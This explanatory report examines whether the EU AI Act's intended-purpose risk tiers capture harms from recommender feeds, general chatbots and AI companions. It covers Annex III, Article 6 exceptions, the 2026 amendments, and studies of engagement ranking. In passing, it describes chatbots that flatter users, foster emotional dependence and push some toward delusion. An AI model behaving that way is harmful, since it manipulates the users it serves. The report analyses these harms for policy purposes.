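# Harms from AI systems classed as low-risk, and whether intended-use risk tiers capture them

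## What "low risk" means and which systems it covers

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, and a system's tier determines what its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has to do. *Employment*, a page of official guidance from the European Commission, classes software that scores or shortlists job applicants from their CVs as high-risk, even where the recruiter may overrule the ranking. A firm might run a few thousand applicants through such software in a year. A video feed or a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is usually in a lower tier, where the Act requires at most a notice that the user is dealing with a machine.

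Two AI systems on the same screen can be classed differently. The European Commission treats a system that places targeted job advertisements on social media as high-risk, because it can affect who learns of a vacancy. The feed that selects the videos around the advertisement is not on any high-risk list. Neither is software that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker, who starts it and is the only person to see the results, although its computation may closely resemble that of a recruiter's software. These systems differ in their intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for a system, as its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation show.

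Researchers, clinicians, regulators and bereaved families have linked feeds and chatbots to compulsive use, flattery, emotional dependence, covert influence and deaths. The evidence for these links ranges from good to little more than an accusation. The questions are what harm people have documented around these systems, and whether classifying systems by intended use captures that harm.

### Risk, harm and the systems concerned

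Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each be interpreted in different ways, and that the choice can change the result. For example, the probability could be the chance that a given user is harmed or the chance that anyone is. If an injury affects one user in a million, any given user is unlikely to suffer it, but among a billion users it is almost certain to happen, about a thousand times.

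In the Act, harm means harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues examine how the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) use the word "health" and find that it covers psychological and public health as well as physical health. The Act also refers to risks to democracy. A teenager's depression, a psychotic episode or a manipulated electorate could therefore all count as harm in the legal sense, so if the classification misses them, the definition of harm is not the reason.

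Three types of system matter most here. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. A conversational assistant is a chatbot that its provider offers for general use, built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). ChatGPT is the best known. An AI companion is a chatbot that its provider designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. Design and marketing distinguish assistants from companions, but people may use an assistant as a companion, for example by confiding in it every night, even if the provider did not intend that use.

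"Low-risk system" is shorthand for any AI system outside the prohibited and high-risk tiers. It is a legal label and does not imply that the system is harmless.

### A category for whatever is left over

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the AI Act's lists, describes four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. The Act defines the upper two tiers by list. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, names nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are either products (or safety components of products) that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for a use listed in Annex III.

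Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with democratic processes. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, has no entry for content feeds or general-purpose chatbots. Some entries come close, including those for systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" and for emotion recognition, which could make a chatbot with that function high-risk. Neither entry covers an ordinary feed that sways voters without being intended to, or an ordinary chatbot that becomes someone's only confidant.

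Systems that the Act's lists leave out go in the lowest tier, minimal risk. Chatbots are one tier higher because the Act requires their providers to disclose that the user is interacting with a machine. This tier is called "transparency risk", or "limited risk" on some official pages. Gasiola and colleagues do not count it as a risk level and describe three tiers, the lowest of which they call a "residual category". They also report that neither the impact assessment behind the Act nor the Commission's later guidelines set out a method for calculating risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did assess the uses they put on Annex III. But a recommender system in the minimal tier is there only because it matched no entry on the lists, and nobody had to measure its effects first.

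Official descriptions blur the difference between having few legal duties and posing little risk. The Commission's announcement of August 2024, excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *European Artificial Intelligence Act Comes into Force*, placed "AI-enabled recommender systems and spam filters" in the minimal tier and explained the absence of duties by "their minimal risk to citizens' rights and safety". That is a claim about actual risk, and it puts a feed that decides what a fourteen-year-old sees for hours in the same tier as a spam filter. Similarly, *Risk levels*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots among applications without particular risks. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* goes further, stating that "Most AI systems do not pose risks."

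The Council's sentence is probably right as a count of systems. Most AI software does routine work, and lawmakers could hardly study every spam filter before its release, so some default category is unavoidable. But the number of systems is a poor guide to how many people are exposed to them, because an inventory tool in one warehouse and a feed with a billion viewers each count as one system.

One member state has since asked the European Commission whether self-help chatbots, which offer mental health support but are not sold as medical devices, should be classed as high-risk. The Commission answered that most of them fit no use listed in Annex III, that the worst might fall under the ban on manipulation, and that it would monitor the rest and collect evidence. It gave similar answers on AI companions and on addictive design, meaning interface features such as endless feeds and autoplay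 that encourage compulsive use, and it pointed to other EU laws that may apply. Most member states that took part in the consultation thought it too early to change either list. Their caution has some basis, since the high-risk rules had not begun to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending law of July 2026, shows that the EU then postponed those rules, so even the provider of the CV tool does not have to follow them yet.

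The same review included a search for harm that had already happened. Officials went through 3,791 incidents from a database of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, covering January 2024 to May 2025. They sorted the incidents into six groups:

- outside the scope of the Act
- likely covered by product safety rules
- likely covered by transparency duties
- hypothetical
- potentially relevant to the prohibitions
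- potentially relevant to Annex III

Only the last two groups, around 30 percent of the total, received closer analysis. No group covered actual injuries from systems that fall within the Act but appear on none of its lists, so such a case could reach the closer analysis only as a candidate for a ban or for one of the eight high-risk areas. The European Commission acknowledges that the database draws mostly on media coverage, that its summaries are short, and that officials often could not tell how to classify an event. A search of this kind will find a death that made the news, but is much less likely to find a milder harm spread across many people, such as poor sleep.

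### How many people use them

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its apps for the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent more than a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The figure includes the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, so it overstates the audience for Meta's feeds by an unknown amount. It also excludes other companies' feeds.

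Chatbots are catching up quickly. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reported more than 1 billion by late August. In September the company announced 1.2 billion. More than 100 million of these users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg.

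The 1.2 billion users may not be 1.2 billion distinct people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, according to which the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop without logging in, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people exists. Meta's daily figure and OpenAI's weekly one are also not directly comparable. Still, after any plausible correction, both services would have far more users than a recruitment tool.

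### Three kinds of harm

Harms around feeds and chatbots differ in how fast they arrive and in whether anyone can point to a victim.

An acute injury happens to one identifiable person at a roughly identifiable time. For example, a user dies by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, or becomes delusional and is hospitalized. There is often a transcript, and the family can go to a doctor or a lawyer. The dispute is usually about whether the system contributed to the injury or whether it would have happened anyway.

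Slow harm also falls on one person, but it builds up over months or years of use. Someone might lose an hour of sleep a night to scrolling a feed, or let friendships lapse in favour of an AI companion that is always available. Each use may be pleasant, and the user may defend the habit. It is hard to tell when the habit became harmful, and even harder to know how the person's life would have gone without it.

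Small effects can add up across a population without leaving any recognisable victim. If a feed or an assistant shifts political opinion by a fraction of a point on average, no individual can show that it changed their mind, and most people's minds will not have changed. The combined shift may still decide a close election, though people disagree about whether effects that small deserve legal attention.

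One system can cause all of these harms. A chatbot that flatters its users may make most of them slightly overconfident, make some dependent on its approval, and help push a very few into delusion. Evidence about one of these harms is little help in estimating the size of the others.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment assigns people by chance either to use a system, or a version of it, or to go without. The groups should then differ at the outset only by luck, so a later difference larger than luck would produce is an effect of the system. No other method establishes cause as firmly, but the result is only the average effect on the people in the experiment over the weeks it lasted. An average near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Experiments can also miss rare harms. If an injury affects one person in 100,000 each year, a year-long experiment with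 20,000 people will probably record no cases in either group, even if the system triples the risk. And when one teenager leaves a social network while all her friends stay, the experiment measures the effect of leaving by herself, which may be very different from the effect of everyone leaving.

An observational study compares people who use a system more with people who use it less, without assigning anyone to either group. It can follow very large numbers of people for years, so it is well suited to studying slow harm. Its weakness is that heavy users already differed from light users. If people who talk to AI companions every day are lonelier than average, the companion may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to use it, or unemployment may have caused both. Researchers can measure the same people repeatedly to see which change came first, but they can adjust only for factors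 they measured, such as income, age or earlier illness. A stronger version uses an accident of history, such as a service reaching some towns or universities before others, because the timing then depends less on users' own choices.

A case report describes what happened to one person or a handful, usually in a clinician's words. It can show that a type of harm occurs and detail what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and how the symptoms developed. It is more persuasive if the symptoms fade when the person stops using the system and return when use resumes. But it doesn't show how common the harm is, because it doesn't count all the people who used the system. Suppose one person in 10,000 suffers a severe mental crisis each year for reasons unrelated to technology. Among a billion weekly users, that makes 100,000 crises a year, nearly all in people who had used the chatbot within days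 of falling ill. Some of these crises will seem linked to the chatbot by coincidence, and case reports can't show how many cases occur beyond that background number.

A court allegation is weaker still when it is filed, because a complaint gives one side's untested account, worded by its lawyers to win. Litigation can still uncover evidence that researchers never see, because courts can compel a company to hand over internal studies, messages and full conversation logs. A civil verdict is a finding that the claim was more likely than not true for a particular plaintiff. This is a lower bar than scientists normally set, and it does not establish the rate of harm among other users. A settlement usually contains no finding about cause. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, as Veiga reports. A company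 may pay such a sum because the evidence against it is strong or because it expects a long run of trials to cost more, and the amount alone does not show which.

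## How laws assign an AI system to a risk tier by its intended use

The provider of an AI system works out its tier before releasing it, mostly by asking what the system is for. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, may check the answer later. Under the AI Act the questions run in roughly this order:

1. Does the system do something that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring? If so, nobody may sell or use it in the EU for that practice.
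2. Does one of the EU safety laws in Annex I apply to the system, or to a product that relies on it for safety, and must an outside body assess the product before sale? If both are true, Article 6(1) makes the system high-risk.
3. Does the system's intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, Article 6(2) makes it high-risk unless an exception applies.
4. Does the system qualify for an exception under Article 6(3), which is meant for systems that play only a minor part in a decision?
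5. Does Article 50 require a notice or a label? Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition are the main cases.

A system that meets none of these criteria is in the minimal tier, where the Act requires little of its provider beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. The fifth question applies regardless of the earlier answers, so the provider of a high-risk chatbot must also tell users that they are talking to a machine.

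The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the answer to the third question only on the system's intended purpose, so the provider does not have to estimate how many people the system will harm or how badly.

### What counts as the intended purpose

*Article 3*, the European Commission's official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its context and conditions, "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". All the evidence of intended purpose therefore comes from the provider, and the definition does not mention records of what users do with the system.

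CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that the concept comes from EU product safety law. The closest model is probably the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which defines a device's intended purpose in nearly the same words, based on its label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. The approach suits products with a recognisable function, such as wheelchairs, because a manufacturer can test a product for that function but not for everything a buyer might do with it.

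In the 2012 case *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a competitor wanted BioSemi's system for recording the electrical activity of the human brain taken off the market because it lacked the certification that medical devices need. The EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so being technically capable of medical use is not enough.

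Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse matters mainly after a system has been classified, because it has no direct bearing on whether the system is high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but providers of minimal-risk systems have no equivalent duty.

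Another company can later change a system's intended purpose. If a recruitment firm takes a general chatbot that is not high-risk and sells it as a tool for scoring applicants, Article 25 of the EU AI Act gives that firm the duties of a high-risk provider. If a lonely user starts confiding in the same chatbot every night, its risk tier and the provider's duties stay the same.

### Exceptions for minor tasks, and the "profiling paradox"

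Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system meets any of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the level applied for. It may improve work a person has already finished, for example by suggesting clearer wording for a campaign text. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, so long as a person properly reviews what it flags. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who decides on a benefit claim.

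The European Commission says all four conditions rest on the idea that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider assesses this itself. If a system meets one condition, there is no separate test of whether it is dangerous, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

The exception does not apply if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or likely behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction. Software that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions could normally qualify for the exception, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal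 characteristics.

By this definition, a video feed constantly profiles its users, since it predicts what each of them will watch next. The Act treats profiling as serious enough to make a system high-risk without exception, yet the systems that profile the most people are in the lowest tier. Nannini, a researcher on AI regulation, calls this the "profiling paradox".

The Act's wording removes the contradiction. The profiling clause applies only to "an AI system referred to in Annex III", so the rule for this route comes to:

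high-risk = listed in Annex III AND (profiles people OR meets none of the four conditions)

The opening words of the profiling clause limit it to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not make all profiling high-risk. A feed that matches no Annex III entry falls outside the clause, however much profiling it does.

The paradox is still a criticism of the policy, though it has a partial answer. The exceptions cover software too marginal to sway a decision about someone's job, schooling or benefits, and software that evaluates the person concerned is hardly marginal. The profiling clause therefore closes a loophole in the rules about such decisions. A video feed evaluates people to choose what they watch next, which is a much smaller decision, made far more often. It is fair to ask whether so many small decisions deserve comparable rules, but the profiling clause was not written to settle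 that.

### Systems offered for almost any use

A general chatbot can draft a letter, grade an essay or rank job applicants, so it cannot be classified by a single use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, its classification depends on how the provider presents the system as a whole. If the provider's materials describe it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This would apply especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

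A provider could not avoid this just by adding a line to its terms of service. Under the draft, if the terms forbid hiring decisions but the provider's advertisements show a recruiter ranking CVs, the advertisements would outweigh the terms. The provider also could not rely on a policy that permits hiring decisions as long as a person reviews them, because human involvement does not change what a system is for.

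The draft reading can be challenged because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, whereas the draft reading would infer it partly from what the provider failed to rule out. A provider could argue that a foreseeable use absent from its documents is misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. One could reply that a company advertising an assistant for any task has specified hiring, since hiring is a task. That reply seems strong against a provider that advertises so broadly, but weaker against one that describes a few ordinary uses and doesn't mention the rest.

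The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), but none appears to have come out by early December. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

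Even on the strictest reading, a chatbot would become high-risk because its provider had not excluded the listed uses. Two chatbots built on the same model could be in different tiers because one company excluded exam grading and hiring more carefully than the other, even though both might be equally likely to flatter a user or become someone's only companion.

### A video feed, a chatbot and a companion

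The table takes three ordinary products through the procedure, on the draft guidelines' reading of Annex III.

| Step | Short-video feed | General chatbot | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 ban | Only if it meets the conditions for a ban, such as harmful manipulation | Same | Same |
| Article 6(1), regulated product | No | Only if sold for a purpose such as treating an illness | Only if sold for a purpose such as treating an illness |
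| Article 6(2), use in Annex III | No, unless built for a listed use such as targeting political advertisements | Depends on how consistently the provider excludes listed uses | Mainly if it infers emotions from voice, face or other biometric data |
| Article 50 notice | None for ranking videos | Yes | Yes |
| Usual tier | Minimal | Transparency | Transparency |

Point 8(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act, on elections, is the high-risk entry that comes closest to covering a social media feed. It applies to systems that are intended to influence votes and whose output people are directly exposed to. The European Commission excludes general recommender systems that carry political posts among other content, though it accepts that they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". It describes the actual result of a system after deployment as "immaterial". A chatbot intended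 to win votes for a campaign would therefore be high-risk even if it persuaded nobody, whereas a general feed would not become high-risk under this entry by unintentionally swinging a referendum.

Recommender systems that specialise in targeting political advertisements are classed as high-risk. EPD wants the final guidelines to state separately that a recommender tuned to promote or suppress electoral content is also high-risk. A platform that deliberately boosted one party's posts would seem to meet the existing test, if someone could prove its aim.

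Chatbots are harder to place under the same entry. The draft lists as high-risk voter advice applications, which ask users about their views and name the party that fits best. A general chatbot can do the same on request. The European Commission would keep a chatbot outside the entry if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or giving only neutral facts about parties and procedures. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool. It welcomes this but finds the point "somewhat buried", and asks the Commission to explain which safeguards would be enough.

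The high-risk entry that comes closest to covering companions is emotion recognition. Article 3(39) limits the term to systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A companion that infers from a caller's tone of voice that she is sad could therefore be high-risk. If it infers this from a typed message saying she had been crying all day, the entry does not apply, although the message may reveal far more. The draft says that the Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk.

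One example in the draft is a smartwatch that uses its wearer's heart rate or voice to infer that the wearer is bored or unhappy, then suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk because of the kind of data it uses, even if nobody else sees the result. The European Commission regards inferring emotions from bodily signals as intrusive and scientifically doubtful, and those concerns apply only in part when a person describes their feelings in words.

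A companion or self-help chatbot might also become high-risk as a medical device. According to the European Commission, a chatbot would probably count as a medical device if its provider markets it for specific mental health conditions or as a guide through therapeutic interventions. It would then be high-risk under Article 6(1) if medical device law also requires an outside body to assess it. A provider that offers similar conversations as "wellbeing support" may avoid both classifications.

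AI companions may yet receive more attention. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, a panel of outside stakeholders, met on 16 November and discussed companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice. The discussion is at an early stage, and any advice would not itself change a system's tier.

### The entry that would have covered feeds

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the Act that added some social media recommender systems to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The entry covered systems that recommend user-posted content on platforms designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In an accompanying recital, Parliament cited their influence on online safety, public opinion and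 elections. The final Act left the entry out.

The final Act has no such entry. Parliament's entry on election influence, proposed in the same text, became point 8(b). Parliament, the Council and the European Commission settled the final wording largely in private, so it is hard to establish why they kept one entry and dropped the other. A likely reason is that the Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their recommender systems.

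Parliament's entry was also based on intended use. It would have made a feed high-risk because its provider meant it to recommend posts on a very large platform, without requiring proof that the provider intended to addict or persuade users. An intended-use test can therefore capture feeds if the list names their ordinary function. Feeds are in their present tier because of what lawmakers chose to list as well as the method of classification.

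Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within its eight existing areas and only if the added use carries a risk at least equal to that of uses already listed. To judge that risk, the Commission must consider how widely people are likely to use the system and how much harm it has done or could do. A provider does not have to consider either at the third question. Evidence of harm can therefore change the list and, as a result, a system's tier.

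A feed that shapes political opinion might fit the eighth area, which includes democratic processes. Lost sleep and emotional dependence on an AI companion are much harder to fit into an area, and adding a new area would take legislation. The Commission does not have to review the areas until 2 August 2028. When it consulted the public on high-risk rules in 2025, around a fifth of the 547 respondents suggested changes such as new uses or new areas, and AI companions and mental health chatbots came up repeatedly.

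### The dates after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amending law of July 2026, delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the start for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's official standards for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service based partly on European Commission data. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

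The rest of the procedure is mostly in force. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of some content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI already applies, while the duties that would follow from classing the chatbot as high-risk are a year away. Even then, most systems released before a cut-off date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

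The amendment also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the bans extend beyond a system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks the law by selling a system without adequate safeguards if its design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.

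An image generator sold for making holiday cards could therefore fall under the new bans because of what it readily produces. Lawmakers targeted a narrow, easily recognised type of output and required providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. For Annex III, lawmakers kept the intended-purpose test. They also added a reference to intended purpose to the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk.

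### Intended use in other laws

US medical device law draws a similar line between therapy and wellness. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to any disease or condition. An app that offers breathing exercises for everyday stress can stay outside device regulation, while the same exercises sold as a treatment for depression may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2024 the FDA cleared one such treatment, Rejoyn, for adults with major depression who already take antidepressants.

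The FDA can look beyond a maker's description of its product. Its rules refer to "objective intent", which the agency may infer from the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as from labels and advertising. The agency may still find that an app is intended for treatment despite a notice that it "is not therapy", if everything else about the app suggests treatment. The draft EU guidelines would give a disclaimer similarly little weight, though under them the evidence of intended use comes mainly from the provider's own materials.

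South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also classifies systems by listed areas of use. A system falls into the Act's upper category, "high-impact" AI, if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in an area such as energy, health care, hiring, lending, transport or the assessment of school pupils. Operators must check whether their systems qualify and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Operators of generative AI have separate duties to notify users and label output, much like those in the EU's transparency tier.

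The Korean definition refers to a system's possible effects and area of use, so it relies less on the provider's stated intention. But the areas the law names do not include feeds or companions, and a serious effect on a user's health would not be enough without a matching area. The Korean government has more power to change this than the European Commission has under Article 7, because it can add entirely new areas by presidential decree.

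## How feeds rank content for engagement, and the political effects

Providers of content feeds usually say that they show people what interests them. Software cannot observe interest directly, so most large feeds predict engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and put posts with high predicted engagement at the top.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

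X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. A feed of this type works in five steps:

1. The system collects candidate posts. X (2026) combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a retrieval system finds elsewhere on the platform.
2. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, repost it, reply to it, and so on.
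3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
4. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.
5. It records what the user does, and the company trains later versions of the model on that record.

The documentation that X published with the first release calls the score a "weighted combination" of predicted engagements. In symbols:

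score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. In April 2023, Twitter's formula covered ten kinds of engagement, including spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023).

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a feed has two posts to order, with these invented probabilities for one user:

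| | A friend's holiday photo | A stranger's insult about a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of clicking "not interested" | 0.1% | 1% |
| Score if a like and a reply each count 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Score if a reply counts 10 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Score if a reply counts 10 and "not interested" counts −30 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first. Raising the weight on replies puts the insult first, and adding a penalty for "not interested" restores the original order. The order changes even though the user and the posts stay the same, and nobody at the company needs to have an opinion about the politician for this to happen.

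The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, and that platforms change their weights often. A study of a feed therefore describes it under the weights used at the time, which the platform may since have replaced.

The fifth step makes the process circular. A post near the top gets more replies partly because more people see it, and those replies affect later rankings. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model this loop mathematically in *Ranking for engagement* and find that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

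### Why people click on things they do not want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform designed only to please its users can still make them worse off. In its example, a host sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

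Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session of scrolling:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
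- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still interested and gains v − W per item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective side has had enough but the impulsive side keeps scrolling, which costs the user W per item. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the phases gives:

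expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average session lasts 10 items and is worth 10 to the user. If the platform finds content with p = 0.9, sessions grow to 19 items but are worth only 1. If it instead keeps p at zero and finds content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer, with q = 0.95, sessions last 20 items and are worth 20. A platform that measures only session length would see almost the same improvement in both cases.

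If p rises a little further, above about 0.91, the expected value of a visit turns negative and the user stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs steadily as p rises, then falls to zero. This could explain why some people delete their accounts while they are among the heaviest users.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement can sometimes be a useful guide to user welfare. If more moreish content is also more valuable, making a feed somewhat more moreish can benefit the user, though further increases do harm. The model also depends on which of a user's preferences count. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches football may be reporting what they think they ought to want, in which case their behaviour is better evidence of what they do want. The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but measuring how often they do requires data from real feeds.

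Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American adults who use X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They then used an AI model to identify the values in posts from each person's "Following" feed, which contains only accounts that person chose, and from the algorithmic "For You" feed. The posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with the user's stated values (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*).

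Replies may be the reason, because X weights them heavily, so arguing with a post may bring a user more posts like it. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. The researchers consider this a likely explanation, but they did not test it by changing the weight on replies.

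Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Algorithmic feeds may suit those users better, or people who like such feeds may become heavy users.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet in random order, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

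Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets normally vary (by convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one). They were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and readers felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers also felt slightly happier on average, so the ranking amplified emotion in general, not just distress.

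Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked selection of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so users' behaviour did not match their stated preference, at least for political tweets.

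The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, ranking highest the ones that person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It removed attacks on the reader's own party but kept about as many attacks on opponents as Twitter's ranking did. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore be more pleasant but more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

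These results are limited by the small pool of twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also recorded how people felt about a party just after reading a tweet, and did not follow them over time to see whether those feelings lasted.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

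Academics working with Meta looked for lasting effects of feed ranking during the 2020 US election. One team, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for up to three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in their affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing one.

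Related experiments removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the results for political attitudes as "robust null effects" in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. These experiments were large studies of real users and are still the strongest evidence against the view that feed algorithms are a main cause of political hostility.

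After the 2020 vote, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess's team did not account for these changes in the chronological feed study. The changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed, so for part of the experiment the study compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual.

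The objection is strongest against the study's finding on exposure to misinformation. It is less clear how far the objection applies to the finding on attitudes, because the critics' evidence covers only what people saw. Meta's normal algorithm might have changed opinions where the cautious one did not, but nobody ran that comparison.

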